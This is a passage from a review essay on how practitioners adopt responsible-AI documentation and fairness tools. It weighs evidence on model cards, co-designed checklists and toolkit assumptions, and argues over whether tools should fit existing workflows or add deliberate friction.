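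Many of the same developers saw little reward for the work. Two had documented ethical issues at length but received no useful response from users. One asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Others withheld details about their training data because it included copyrighted material or could help a competitor. A five-minute template would not give these developers a reason to publish more.

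Time still matters to some developers, one of whom complained that reading a very long page about model cards involved too much of a learning curve. Software can fill in a field that people almost always leave blank, as it does with the automatically written environmental sections. That approach suits facts a computer can measure, such as the energy used in training, but is much less suitable for deciding which uses of a model would be harmful.

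The evidence suggests that a lack of knowledge and reward matters more than a lack of time, at least for limitations and risks. But the fill rates alone cannot separate these three causes, and 17 interviews are too few to show how common each one is. The causes also affect each other, since people rarely set aside time to learn something that nobody rewards.

To test whether good cards attract users, Liang and colleagues compared downloads before and after they added the 42 cards, with 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads rose by 2.2% in the first batch of 26 models, about the same as in the control group, and by 29% in the second batch of 16. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second. Such different results from two small batches don't establish that good cards increase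 downloads.

### What downloads, stars and filled forms leave out

Popular models tend to have fuller cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that the cards of the most downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. Kadasi and colleagues suggest that either could cause the other, because developers may write more once a model has users.

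Downloads are a poor count of users. Wu and colleagues note that downloads include automatic retrievals by other software. A team whose system reinstalls a fairness toolkit 20 times each working day would generate about 5,000 downloads a year, while a company that keeps its own copy could supply 500 developers from a single download. Likes on Hugging Face measure something different, and their correlation with downloads was only 0.36.

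A GitHub star is like a bookmark. A developer who starred AI Fairness 360 in 2019 and never opened it again still adds to its total. Forks, which are copies of a repository, take slightly more commitment. AI Fairness 360 had 838 when Mim and colleagues counted, and some may belong to people improving the toolkit and others to students who needed it for one assignment. Neither count includes work inside private company repositories.

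A completed form can be just as misleading. In Erfan's study, 99.99% of the models had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text. A checker that counted filled fields would have given nearly all the models full marks for their descriptions.

Fields with real content can mislead too. When Kadasi and colleagues retested models whose cards reported a performance score, about 88% did worse than the card stated. They mostly had to use different test data from the developers, so they go too far in describing this as overstatement. The scores may have been accurate on the original data but still misled users about how the models would perform on their own data.

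An effective model card can reduce downloads. A clear limitations section should persuade some people that the model is wrong for their purpose, and if they read it before downloading, they won't download the model, which Liang's experiment would have counted as a loss.

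## Studies inside companies: deadlines, adaptation and support

Public records rarely show why people use or ignore a tool, so researchers have to ask them about their jobs. Researchers who have asked report that deadlines limit what teams do, as toolmakers assume. They also report that teams do a lot of work to adapt a tool before using it, and that people often don't know who is allowed to act on the result.

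### A fairness checklist designed with its users

Checklists may suit busy teams because they are short and need no code, but airline pilots have misused pre-flight checklists, with catastrophic results, and surgeons at first refused to use surgical ones. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, attribute this partly to designers who left out the people who would use the checklists. They therefore designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, of whom 15 were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The rest included designers, software engineers and consultants.

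The researchers held 14 interviews while drafting a checklist with six stages, from envisioning a system to monitoring it after release. They then ran 27 workshops of 90 minutes each. Participants stuck notes on the checklist to suggest changes, additions and removals, and put colored dots beside items their team would find especially easy or hard. The researchers revised the checklist after each of two rounds.

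In the participants' companies, fairness work mostly depended on volunteers and luck. An engineer would happen to notice a problem and mention it to whoever sat nearby. One software engineer said, "I get paid to go fast", and explained that competitors worked to a weekly schedule. Another participant said there was no checkpoint for raising problems, so the only way to raise one was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Some participants worried that this would harm their careers.

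Participants felt strongly that a checklist must match their team's existing workflow. The researchers arranged the items by stage of development instead of by ethical principle, and asked participants for "pause points", moments when a team already stops and could go through some items. Most participants could name one for each stage. This kind of workflow fit is useful because it gives people a time to raise a concern without interrupting anyone.

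Two kinds of checklist item did not fit how teams worked. Most participants expected difficulty consulting the people a system might affect, often because they lacked the resources. Several also expected trouble monitoring fairness after release, when their teams tracked speed, revenue and user numbers but not fairness. Madaio and colleagues kept both kinds of item, and added consultation to every stage, because they wanted the checklist to help teams change how their companies worked. A toolmaker following the usual design requirements would probably have cut both.

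The researchers also left out numerical pass marks, after one manager warned that a target such as "have you met this number of things?" would be easy to game. However, the 48 participants were describing how a checklist might work, and the researchers had not yet tried it with teams on real projects.

### What teams do to a checklist before using it

The checklist came with an instruction to customize it, as many such tools do. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what customizing it involves. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organizations for about an hour each. Participants described a recent project, customized the checklist while thinking aloud, and drew a storyboard of how their team had adapted or would adapt it.

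Only three of the 13 had used this checklist, and a fourth had used Deon. The other nine were mostly predicting what they would do. Deng and colleagues cite the study in their 2026 review as a sign that practitioners now customize fairness checklists, but it can't show this for most of its participants.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding items | A manager of health data projects described adding rules about legally protected patient information |
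| Regrouping items | A policy adviser would replace the six stages with modules, such as ideation, fairness testing and affected groups |
| Skipping items | A product manager asked whether a team could bypass stages that weren't relevant to it |
| Turning items into tasks | The policy adviser liked an item about who gains or loses power from a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it |
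| Moving items to another process | The policy adviser would put them into existing privacy reviews, to avoid "review fatigue" |
| Moving items into other software | A cloud architect wanted them in the planning and experiment tools that clients already use |

Some of these changes carry risks. Moving fairness items into the privacy review is a sensible shortcut because that review is already in the schedule and includes people with the power to question a project. But privacy reviewers may see only privacy problems and miss, for example, that a hiring model keeps every applicant's data safe but treats one group badly.

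Removing items can cause trouble later. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that filled in a data card (a documentation template much like a datasheet) for one dataset, then adapted it for another they believed was similar. The first version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, and the team left them out again.

The participants mostly expected a product, program or project manager to adapt the checklist, with data scientists advising on which parts applied, whereas toolmakers often assume that data scientists will be the main users. One data scientist in health care would also have included clinicians, nurses and the person who handles billing. The manager of health data projects said the team discussed its ethics checklist during a half-day kickoff meeting or in a separate meeting.

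A usability test would miss nearly all of this, because an evaluator gives each participant the same finished checklist, a prepared task and no colleagues to consult. The researchers did not time the work, but suppose, with invented figures, that six people spend an hour deciding which items apply, their manager spends eight hours turning those items into tasks, and ticking the boxes takes half an hour. A test of the published checklist might record only that half hour and miss the 14 hours of work before it. Two teams might also adapt the checklist so differently that a test of the original would reveal little about either version.

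Adapting a checklist may itself be useful. The manager of health data projects said that discussing race and gender early prevented arguments later. If someone asked why those columns were in the model, the team could recall that it needed them to measure the effect on each group. Seven of the 11 practitioners in the 2022 observation sessions tried to make a model fair by removing or ignoring such columns, and a similar discussion might have stopped them. A toolmaker who supplied a tailored checklist would spare the team a meeting but might also remove the reason for the discussion. Nobody in the study compared teams that adapted a checklist with teams that received a finished one, so the only evidence for the benefit is that participants believed in it.

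### Documentation in daily work

Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 people on four teams at one large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They then asked the participants to answer the 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* about a recent dataset from their own work, and interviewed them again.

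The teams already had some documentation, scattered across wikis, shared notebooks, slide presentations, emails and code repositories. Several participants considered the code that produced a dataset the best record of it, partly because separate documents go out of date. One team had written its own short datasheet after it couldn't use an otherwise valuable dataset because nobody had recorded where the data came from.

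Participants thought documentation was useful, but they did not connect the datasheet questions with responsible AI, even though some questions cover consent and demographic groups. They cared more about recording whether the company had approved a dataset for a particular use than about whether anyone should use it that way. When they couldn't answer a question, they typically didn't ask a colleague.

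This seems to conflict with Boyd's experiment, in which some engineers raised ethical issues while reading a datasheet. The difference may be due to the material, since Boyd's engineers had photographs of faces and a plan to identify suspicious people in shops, whereas many of the 14 were documenting text, event logs or business metrics. Writing a datasheet about familiar data may also prompt less thought than reading someone else's datasheet about unfamiliar data.

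Participants complained about the length of the exercise, and wanted documentation built into their usual software and automated wherever possible. The complaints were partly due to the setup, because Heger and colleagues had put all the questions into a 15-page Word document and left out the advice on when to answer each one. For that reason, they did not regard the study as an evaluation of datasheets. They recommended better integration with existing tools but, like Gebru and colleagues, thought that full automation would undermine reflection.

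The 14 participants worked for a company that had the resources for documentation. In *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners from a wider range of companies. Twelve worked at companies that sell AI platforms, eight at very large technology companies and four at consulting firms. All were already involved in documentation, so the sample probably overstates how diligent industry is.

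Even these practitioners struggled to explain to colleagues why documentation was worth doing. A start-up founder called it a "luxury". Some engineers preferred technical projects because documentation did not affect their performance reviews or promotions. A person in charge of documentation at a large company said that people who write model cards get very little from them and see no reason to spend time recording what they already know.

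A faster template would save the writer time, but other people would still get most of the benefit. Managers can change that by rewarding the work. One participant said people make a real effort when leadership pushes for it. At another company, a product manager presented their team's model cards at a company-wide meeting, and other teams asked how to make their own. That company's leaders already supported transparency, so the presentation might not have achieved much at a company without that support.

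Documentation can also save time later. One engineer in the study said that looking back at records of earlier work saved the team a lot of time. Neither research team measured how long documentation took, so we can't tell from these studies whether it saves more time than it takes. Participants in the earlier study had the form for an average of 14 days between interviews, but that doesn't show how long they worked on it.

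### What has changed since 2023

Deng and colleagues found that before 2022, study participants rarely knew much about toolkits such as Fairlearn, but in studies published since 2023, many already use them at work and some alter them. For example, practitioners customize SHAP's output to highlight the inputs their own stakeholders care about. Some companies have created specialist jobs in responsible AI, and managers now include documentation in a few practitioners' performance targets.

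Some of the apparent growth in toolkit use may come from a change in who takes part in the studies. The 2022 observation study only accepted practitioners who had never used a fairness toolkit, while Smith, Burke and Fiesler's 2025 study recruited fairness experts, so comparing the two would show more use even if nothing had changed. A 2025 study by Vaast, described by Deng and colleagues, gives stronger evidence because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously, though awareness can grow without any change in how a company builds its products.

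People use Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a guide for designers and product teams, in their ordinary work. According to the review, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners credited the guidebook with revealing risks to customers that they had overlooked. The review also lists this study among several showing that general guidelines need significant adaptation to a particular field, and among those in which teams usually consulted users only after settling the main features. A team that discovers a risk to customers that late may have to undo finished work to address it.

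Many of the fairness experts interviewed by Smith, Burke and Fiesler had already built dedicated pipelines for fairness testing, so they had little left to install or learn. They still named unreasonable time limits as a key obstacle and often had to settle for superficial tests, which suggests that having the right software is not enough. Fairness specialists commonly work within a schedule and budget set by the product team, and company leaders often resist fairness work that would cost money or delay a launch.

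More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies often give responsible AI work low priority. Responsible AI teams are often severely understaffed, and companies tend to assign engineers to the main product first. People who do responsible AI work take on tasks outside their job descriptions, which many studies link to burnout. New specialist roles helped somewhat in 2024 and 2025, but there are still far fewer responsible AI staff than product staff.

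More than 100 of the studies also report that responsible AI tools, guidelines and policies are too abstract for daily development. One of them, a 2024 survey by Bughin of over 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, found that companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology firms because the guidelines were not matched to specific stages of development. Another frequent complaint is that tools focus on a model's outputs and offer little help with earlier work, such as labeling data or deciding what to predict.

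These totals count papers, not companies, and they combine six years of research. They show that the complaints have persisted, but not whether they have become less common. Only 19 of the 161 papers, including Farsight, proposed a new tool or process for a particular application, field or stage of work.

### Start-ups and people who are not engineers

Small companies find this work especially hard to support. Crockett and colleagues (2021), whom Deng and colleagues cite, found that practitioners in small businesses and start-ups recognized that testing their models for bias was important. But a company that may run out of money has little time for it, and usually has no responsible AI team to help.

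The idea of workflow fit also applies less well to some start-ups. Participants from start-ups in the 2020 checklist study said they had no formal process for any part of software development. Large companies could add fairness items to an existing privacy or security review, but these start-ups had no such review. A toolmaker could still make its code compatible with scikit-learn, but it could not fit the toolkit into regular discussions of problems if the company held none.

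Much of the work also falls to people who don't write code. Designers, user researchers and program managers often coordinate between teams, and user researchers can turn users' complaints into something engineers can act on. A tool's resemblance to a Python library doesn't help these people, who need results they can understand and explain.

Engineers often lack training in presenting a fairness test or a SHAP chart to managers and compliance staff. Product managers and compliance staff struggle to turn a policy into instructions for engineers, and some have underestimated how much work a fairness test requires. In the hiring example, a developer and a manager could both use their own tools well and still misunderstand each other. The developer might report a gap of 15 points to a manager who doesn't know whether that is large, while the manager asks for a "fair" model without choosing a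 metric.

### Toolkits for classifiers and work on generative AI

Most fairness toolkits are for classifiers, but practitioners who build chatbots want to assess whole conversations for problems such as false statements, emotional manipulation and an inappropriate tone. Deng and colleagues report that standard fairness libraries have almost nothing for this. A generative model can produce a huge range of outputs, and it is often unclear which groups an output affects.

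Suppose the company in the hiring example replaces its classifier with a language model that writes a paragraph about each of the 200 applicants. `MetricFrame` needs a comparable value for each person, so it can't use the paragraphs directly. The team could ask people to rate each paragraph as favorable or unfavorable, then compare the share of favorable ratings in groups A and B. At three minutes per paragraph, one rater would need ten hours. The call to Fairlearn would take seconds, but its result would depend entirely on the ratings.

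Using another AI model as the rater would be much quicker, but the team would have to check whether that model rates the same words differently when they describe people from different groups. Even a sound comparison of favorable ratings could miss paragraphs that praise women for being helpful and men for being brilliant.

The division of work between companies makes testing harder still. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may not know how the model's developer trained it, and the developer may not have access to data about the chatbot's users. A bias test could need information from both companies, but their usual workflows don't include working with each other.

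Most of the studies in the review concern predictive models, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI. They call for studies inside frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and stakes may create different problems.

### What happens when people already care

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) tested whether many of these problems disappear among people who strongly believe in the purpose of their work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including technology developers, researchers, law enforcement officers and people from civil society organizations. Their circumstances differ a lot from those of an ordinary product team, but lack of concern is unlikely to explain what they did or failed to do.

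Their ethical concerns still got lost at several points. Some people did not recognize a problem. One investigator, asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial or national profiling, had nothing more to add. Others recognized a problem but gave priority to something else. A specialist in online investigations dismissed privacy objections wherever people were being exploited, while someone else who worked with law enforcement accepted limits on identifying individuals for the sake of human rights.

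Others could not do what they had decided they ought to do. One developer wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for assessing the risk of forced labor. The fellowship that paid for the project provided no money, contacts or authority for this, and the developer lost motivation. A team building a screening tool for workers did have time for fieldwork, which one member called a "luxury" of being at a research institute. That team decided not to collect workers' photographs because doing so could cause harm, even though frontline staff had supported collecting them.

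That decision would be hard to detect with a fairness toolkit, because no metric covers photographs that a team chose not to collect. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that a fixed checklist may also be too rigid for such decisions, and recommend that teams record the options they rejected and why. They found that people were helped to act on concerns by spare time and resources, experience of more than one professional setting, and a mandate from an organization that would last long enough to carry the decision through. These findings come from participants' accounts of 14 varied careers, so the three conditions are better treated as plausible causes than as measured ones.

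### Too little time, knowledge or authority

Almost all of this evidence consists of people describing their own employers, which could distort it. Employees may protect a company's reputation, or blame the company for something they neglected themselves. "I had no time" is probably easier to tell a researcher than "I didn't understand the metric", so lack of time may be somewhat overreported, although the same complaint from so many companies is unlikely to be just an excuse. Chang and Custis let participants remove passages from their transcripts, which may have encouraged frankness in the interview but could also have removed the most awkward details.

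We can't tell from the review which explanation matters most, because more than 120 of its 161 studies mention low priority and more than 120 mention lack of knowledge. At least 80 must therefore mention both. It helps to consider how each explanation would affect a team's decision to run a fairness check, and whether a faster tool would change that decision.

When a team has too little time, a faster tool can help, but only by reducing the hours people spend on the tool itself. In a hypothetical 20-hour check, a team might spend three hours installing and learning the toolkit, five getting permission to use data about applicants' groups, four interpreting the results, and eight discussing them with lawyers and managers. Eliminating the installation and learning time would save 15% of the total, though a small team with the data already at hand might save a much larger share. But people also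 choose what to make time for in the schedule. A product manager in the 2020 study said that when a team has too much to do, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". If a company doesn't count a fairness check as part of the job, a team can easily drop it even if the check takes only an hour.

Clear explanations beside each metric could help developers who know too little about responsible AI, as could a colleague who knows the subject. A faster tool would not be enough by itself. The practitioners who answered datasheet questions without seeing their ethical purpose would probably have missed it in a quicker form too. A tool that saves three hours on installation would help indirectly if the company let the developer spend that time learning what the metrics mean, but not if it moved the release forward instead.

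**Some teams lack the authority to act on the results, or don't know who has it.** Several participants in the 2024 checklist study wanted someone with expertise to approve completed items, but most didn't think their organization had such a person. A product manager did not know who could make the final "go" or "no-go" decision after a fairness test. The manager of health data projects said that data scientists often don't make the decision, but that a checklist could help them force a discussion with the people who do. A faster tool would produce results sooner but wouldn't settle who decides what to do with them.

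The survey by Voria and colleagues found no significant link between organizational support and toolkit use, but it asked about resources and technical setup, not about the power to delay a release. Companies can grant that power through steering committees or oversight boards for responsible AI, which some have set up. According to Deng and colleagues, boards that review algorithms and take outside views are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority or a role in the main development process. Teams have found it easier to win support when customers asked for explanations of a model, or when a law such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gave managers a reason to worry.

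Accessibility, or making products usable by people with disabilities, is an encouraging precedent. A manager in the 2020 study recalled that teams at first wouldn't delay a release over accessibility problems, but that now "they definitely block shipping". The company had a checklist for accessibility too, which the manager said made the issues clear even when only one person asked for a review. That person no longer had to keep complaining to be heard, because the company had agreed in advance that a failed item was reason enough to stop a release.

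## Arguments over whether tools should fit existing ways of working

The accessibility checklist that could stop a release worked by getting in people's way. Evaluators of responsible AI tools usually give credit for the opposite. Berman and colleagues object to this, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Responsible AI tools exist because the usual ways of developing AI do not reliably produce fair, transparent or accountable systems.
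2. A tool therefore has to change some of those ways of working to achieve its purpose.
3. Evaluators who use fit with existing work as a benchmark give better marks to tools that change less.
4. Their evaluations may therefore favor tools that change nothing.

Berman and colleagues ask evaluators to consider whether a tool should be subordinate to existing ways of working, given its purpose. They still want usability testing, because it removes obstacles to adoption.

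### How well the objection holds up

Plenty of evidence shows that usual practice falls short, but practice also changes. Deng and colleagues report that, in studies published since 2023, many practitioners describe established procedures for fairness testing, and some teams look for bias in their data while still deciding what problem to solve. A tool that fits the way such a team works may support good habits.

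The claim that a tool has to change ways of working can refer to people's decisions or to their software and daily routine. A tool has no effect unless it changes some decisions, but it can do that while the software and routine stay the same. Suppose the company in the hiring example adds a fairness metric to the automatic tests it already runs, and a gap of more than 10 points blocks the release until a named manager explains it in writing. Developers do nothing new on most days, but the test blocks the model with the 15-point gap.

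So a tool can disturb a team's software, its decisions, both or neither:

| | Decisions stay the same | Decisions change |
|---|---|---|
| **Software stays the same** | A metric runs on every release and nobody reads it | A metric in the existing tests blocks a release |
| **Software changes** | Developers convert their data to get a number they then ignore | A separate datasheet leads the team to replace its labels |

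The objection is right about evaluators who mark a tool down for making developers reconsider a decision. Few would do this on purpose, but a usability test can easily do it by accident. Suppose two developers each take 40 minutes over a fairness check. One spends 30 of them converting data into a toolkit's format, while the other spends 30 finding out that "qualified" means a past manager's opinion. A test that timed them would record the same result for both, and both developers might call the tool slow.

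Some toolmakers want a tool both to fit existing workflows and to disrupt them. Of the 37 publications that Berman and colleagues studied, at least seven require a tool to fit existing workflows, and at least seven say its purpose is to make people reflect on or disrupt their usual work. Three do both. One of the three, about a documentation template, invites teams to adapt the template to their "organizational infrastructure and workflows", then argues that companies will have to change that infrastructure, and their incentives, to accommodate it. These aims are consistent if the template should fit the software and disrupt how decisions are made, but an evaluator who isn't told this will probably measure whichever effect is easier to measure.

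The objection therefore shows that good fit is no evidence that a tool works, and that some delays should count in a tool's favor, but it doesn't show that good fit is bad. Another publication in the collection compares an automated tool with an interactive one and warns that automation is efficient but may leave users understanding less because they explore less.

### The user that toolkits are written for

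In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined the assumptions in AI ethics toolkits about the people who will use them. In May and June 2021 they gathered 57 candidates from earlier reviews and from the kind of Google search a practitioner might make. They dropped 30 for reasons such as being unrelated to AI or showing little sign of use. Of the remaining 27, technology companies had produced 16, and 11 included open-source code. Each researcher read a third of the toolkits and took notes on their descriptions of ethics, users, the work involved and the organization where it would happen. The three then sorted their notes into themes.

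Most of the toolkits present ethics as technical work for a data scientist or an engineering team. Many also describe fairness as a social problem and urge users to involve the people a system affects, but give little guidance on how to find those people or work with them. One recommends a "neutral user researcher" without explaining what would make a researcher neutral.

The toolkits offer even less help with company politics. Deon's documentation describes its audience as developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". According to a set of cards from the design firm IDEO, anyone on a team should be able to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature doesn't feel human-centered. Employees whose managers ignore the flag need other help, but only one of the 27 toolkits had resources for employees who want to organize to gain more power at work.

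A guide for consumer businesses recommends that business goals and ethics checks guide technical choices, and that executives settle stalemates. Wong and colleagues cite this as a sign that some toolmakers don't want ethics to disturb corporate priorities much. That reading seems fair, but the guide at least names someone who can make a decision, someone many teams say they lack.

Wong and colleagues would keep toolkits, but they recommend more support for non-technical work, more help with involving people who aren't engineers, and treating ethics as a problem for groups to act on together. For example, a toolkit could include an exercise for mapping who has power over a decision. Fairlearn's maintainers have since added explanations of some social science concepts to their user guide.

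The analysis covers what toolmakers wrote, not how people use the toolkits. Six people could use a toolkit together in a meeting even if it was written for one engineer. The sample is also small and entirely in English. Michael Madaio co-wrote this analysis, the review by Berman and colleagues, and both checklist studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

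### Four assumptions about developers

These toolkits and the usual design requirements suggest that the typical user is an engineer who works alone, is mainly short of time, can act on whatever the tool reveals, and cares more about getting an answer than about learning.

Working alone is the least realistic part of these evaluations. Berman and colleagues found that evaluations tend to put one person in front of one tool, although people build AI in teams and often learn software from more experienced colleagues. Testing people alone can make a tool look harder to learn than it is, because a participant struggling with a tutorial might have got quick help from a colleague at work. It can also make the tool look easier to use for its real purpose, because the participant doesn't have to persuade anyone of the result.

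Developers do lack time, and the observed sessions showed how carelessly people can work when they are in a hurry. But practitioners complain roughly as often about missing knowledge as about missing time, so it is wrong to assume that time is the main thing they lack.

Developers differ in their power to act on a finding. In a start-up, the engineer who finds a problem may also decide what to release. In a large company, as Berman and colleagues point out, a practitioner who found a documentation template easy to use in a test may be unable to get a manager's support for filling it in at work. Evaluators can hide this difficulty by telling participants to imagine that they are the decision-maker.

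The hardest question to settle is whether developers want toolkits to give them answers or to teach them, because many seem to want both. Most respondents to the 2022 survey expected to use a toolkit for learning, but the same people might well want a single number just before a release. Toolmakers who ask only about what developers need at that point will wrongly conclude that they don't want to learn.

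### The case for deliberate friction

Friction here means anything that deliberately slows a user down, such as a question, a warning or a compulsory pause. The argument for it is that people make many important choices out of habit, and an interruption gives them a chance to notice that they are choosing. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) traces the idea mainly to human-computer interaction research, where slowing down means making time for reflection, discussion and contact with the people a system affects.

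Coding agents strengthen the argument. According to the paper, most of the older literature assumes that developers write their own code and so have time to think as they write. An agent removes most of that time, so developers need to ask the questions while they can still act on the answers. In the hiring example, "Who decided that these applicants were qualified?" is a useful question before an agent trains the model. It is less welcome when the finished product is awaiting approval, although discarding an afternoon of an agent's work is easier than discarding a month of one's own.

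The simplest form of friction is a warning. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) sets out criteria for judging software that builds hiring models automatically. One criterion is an explicit warning when a model or dataset shows statistically significant unfairness. Whether the warning appears depends heavily on the number of applicants. With 100 in each group and selection rates of 60% and 45%, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the warning appears. With 40 in each group and the same rates, the p-value is about 0.18 and no warning appears. A warning based on equal opportunity would not appear in either case, because the equal opportunity gap is zero. Developers who get used to warnings may assume that a model has passed the fairness check when none appears.

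Questions can do more than warnings because they don't require the software to detect the problem. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) built 24 cards that pair human values with possible harms, for designers still working out what an AI product should do. They wanted the cards to create "productive friction" by making conflicts between values hard to ignore. They showed 30 designers two video walkthroughs of the cards and an accompanying guide to what AI can do, then asked for ratings out of seven. The ratings averaged 6.47 for usefulness but 5.57 for likelihood of adoption.

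Twenty-six of the 30 were hesitant because they would have to leave the design software they normally worked in. Twenty-one complained about the sliders for scoring a product idea on each value. One designer asked what the difference was between a 5 and a 6 on trust, and expected to skip the slider. Two others praised the cards for prompting them to "slow down".

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues responded by moving the toolkit into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. They removed the sliders, kept the questions, and added a chart on which a team can set two conflicting values against each other. The revised toolkit still disrupted how people made decisions, but it no longer disrupted their use of software. The sliders also show that friction can be worthless, because they made people stop and think about a number that meant nothing.

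This is good evidence about why designers might avoid a tool, but weaker evidence that the friction helps, because the 30 participants had only watched videos. Twelve designers later tried the new version in a design exercise and were interviewed, but the exercise and interviews can't show whether it changed any product.

### Two sets of cards compared

*Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at which features help people consider values. Value sensitive design means finding out what matters to the people a technology affects and taking it into account throughout the design process. The researchers held four online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, 16 of whom were students.

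Participants had 30 minutes with each of two toolkits to list what a team should do to make a health chatbot responsible. Nokia's toolkit has 20 cards with open-ended prompts, such as one about having an ethics committee approve the intended uses. Users see the cards in a fixed order and type their answers into boxes. MIT's AI Blindspots has seven cards with examples, case studies and recommendations, and users can jump between them.

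| | Ideas with Nokia's cards | Ideas with MIT's cards |
|---|---|---|
| Used Nokia's first (8 people) | 84 | 35 |
| Used MIT's first (9 people) | 69 | 42 |

Participants averaged 9.0 ideas each with Nokia's cards and 4.5 with MIT's. But Nokia's toolkit had almost three times as many cards, and each person produced fewer ideas per card with it (about 0.45) than with MIT's (about 0.65). Participants had also matched Nokia's cards to values in an earlier exercise, so they already knew those cards. Two of the four researchers worked at Nokia Bell Labs. The totals therefore don't show that open-ended prompts work better than examples.

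Four participants liked the fixed order because it made them consider each card instead of skipping those they assumed were irrelevant, while three preferred to move around freely. All 17 appreciated the examples and case studies, though one thought a case study could "pigeon-hole" people into seeing a problem in only one way. Nine considered MIT's cards better for working alone and Nokia's better for teams.

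Some of the friction was merely annoying. One participant pointed out that they could type anything into Nokia's boxes and still get a "well done", which is worse than no feedback if it persuades a team that its work is finished. Another complained that a toolkit kept showing the prompt "have you considered this?", and answered, "no, and I didn't have time to". Sadek and colleagues attribute these complaints to a lack of practical help. Several participants wanted links to specific tools, or software that would check their code for problems.

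The workshops led to six guidelines for toolmakers:

- use open-ended prompts to encourage collaboration
- include examples and name the people affected, to build empathy
- let users return to the toolkit at different stages
- give feedback that responds to what the user wrote
- produce results that a team can save and share
- build values into the recommendations, so that users have less to think about

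The final guideline conflicts with the case for friction. Four participants were glad that they did not have to consider values they found secondary, such as courtesy, because the cards took care of them. Sadek and colleagues defend this as helpful until practitioners are able or willing to consider such values themselves. That may be realistic, but practitioners have little reason to start considering these values if a toolkit does it for them.

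### What outsiders want from the same documents

People other than developers also read model cards and datasheets. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people who inform AI policy or advocacy from outside the industry. Thirteen worked in civil society and six in law or regulation, and all but three were in the US. In hour-long sessions in 2023, participants described the questions an ideal document would answer, then thought aloud while reading a real one from Google, Microsoft or Meta.

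They considered such documents valuable but had four main worries:

- The contents suit technology companies better than the people a system affects.
- Companies publish documents for their most admirable models and not for the troubling ones.
- Disclosure becomes a substitute for fixing the problem.
- A list of limitations shifts responsibility from the company to the user.

One researcher was pleased that a model card dealt with unequal accuracy in face recognition but feared that companies would stop there, saying "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Another read Meta's explanation of how Instagram chooses posts and wanted the full list of rules, suspecting that the company had picked a harmless one as its example.

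Participants also wanted to know who had defined the problem, how staff incentives had affected technical choices, and what the data labelers had earned. Some wanted documents for unfinished models so that they could raise objections before release. A developer choosing between two models needs almost none of this information. Collecting it would take the writer more time and might involve the legal department. One participant noted that the legal department has good reason to discourage a company from listing harms it knows about. If a toolmaker shortened a template to suit developers, these questions would probably be among the first it cut.

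Participants also wanted information that ordinary people could understand and act on, so making the document longer would not be enough. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that companies may have to narrow each document's purpose rather than expect one to serve everybody, which would probably mean writing more than one.

Participants were partly guessing about companies' motives, since none of them spoke as insiders. They also spoke more on behalf of affected people than as affected people themselves. The researchers did the work at Microsoft, and some of the people they contacted refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. Those who agreed may therefore be friendlier to the industry than most of their colleagues, so the study may understate the criticism.

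### The case for fitting in

The best argument for workflow fit is that tools have no effect if nobody uses them. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) cites a survey in which AI practitioners reported that ethics guidelines had very little effect on their behavior, and a review that found most available tools severely limited in usability. It concludes that tools need to be relatable and suited to their context. The 26 designers' reluctance to leave their usual software also supports workflow fit.

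How much a tool's fit with existing ways of working matters depends on how many teams use the tool and how often using it changes a decision. Suppose 60 teams out of 100 would use an easy tool, and it would change an important decision for 2% of them, or 1.2 teams. A demanding tool that changes such a decision for 20% of its users would match that with six teams, do better with ten (2.0) and do worse with five (1.0). In this invented example, the demanding tool needs only a tenth as many users because it is ten times as effective. If the easy tool never changes a decision, wider adoption will not help. Published evaluations contain far more about how many teams use a tool than about how often it changes a decision.

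A good argument for building checks into existing tests and reviews is that the checks can become routine and no longer depend on someone brave enough to bring them up. Habit was also the strongest predictor of toolkit use in the adoption survey. But routine checks can be superficial. Deng and colleagues found that companies in finance, human resources and health care often make fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assign people with the expertise to do it. Practitioners in recent studies also worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise.

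Friction can also produce routines that developers follow without thinking. If a warning appears 20 times a day, a developer sees about 400 in a working month. If only one of them matters, dismissing the warning is right 399 times, and the developer will quickly learn to do so without reading it. Other developers will avoid the tool altogether. This is a strong argument against frequent or vague interruptions, but a much weaker one against requiring a written answer to a single question before the team settles on its labels.

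These replies give convincing reasons for a tool to avoid changing a team's software wherever possible, but little reason for it to avoid changing the team's decisions.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

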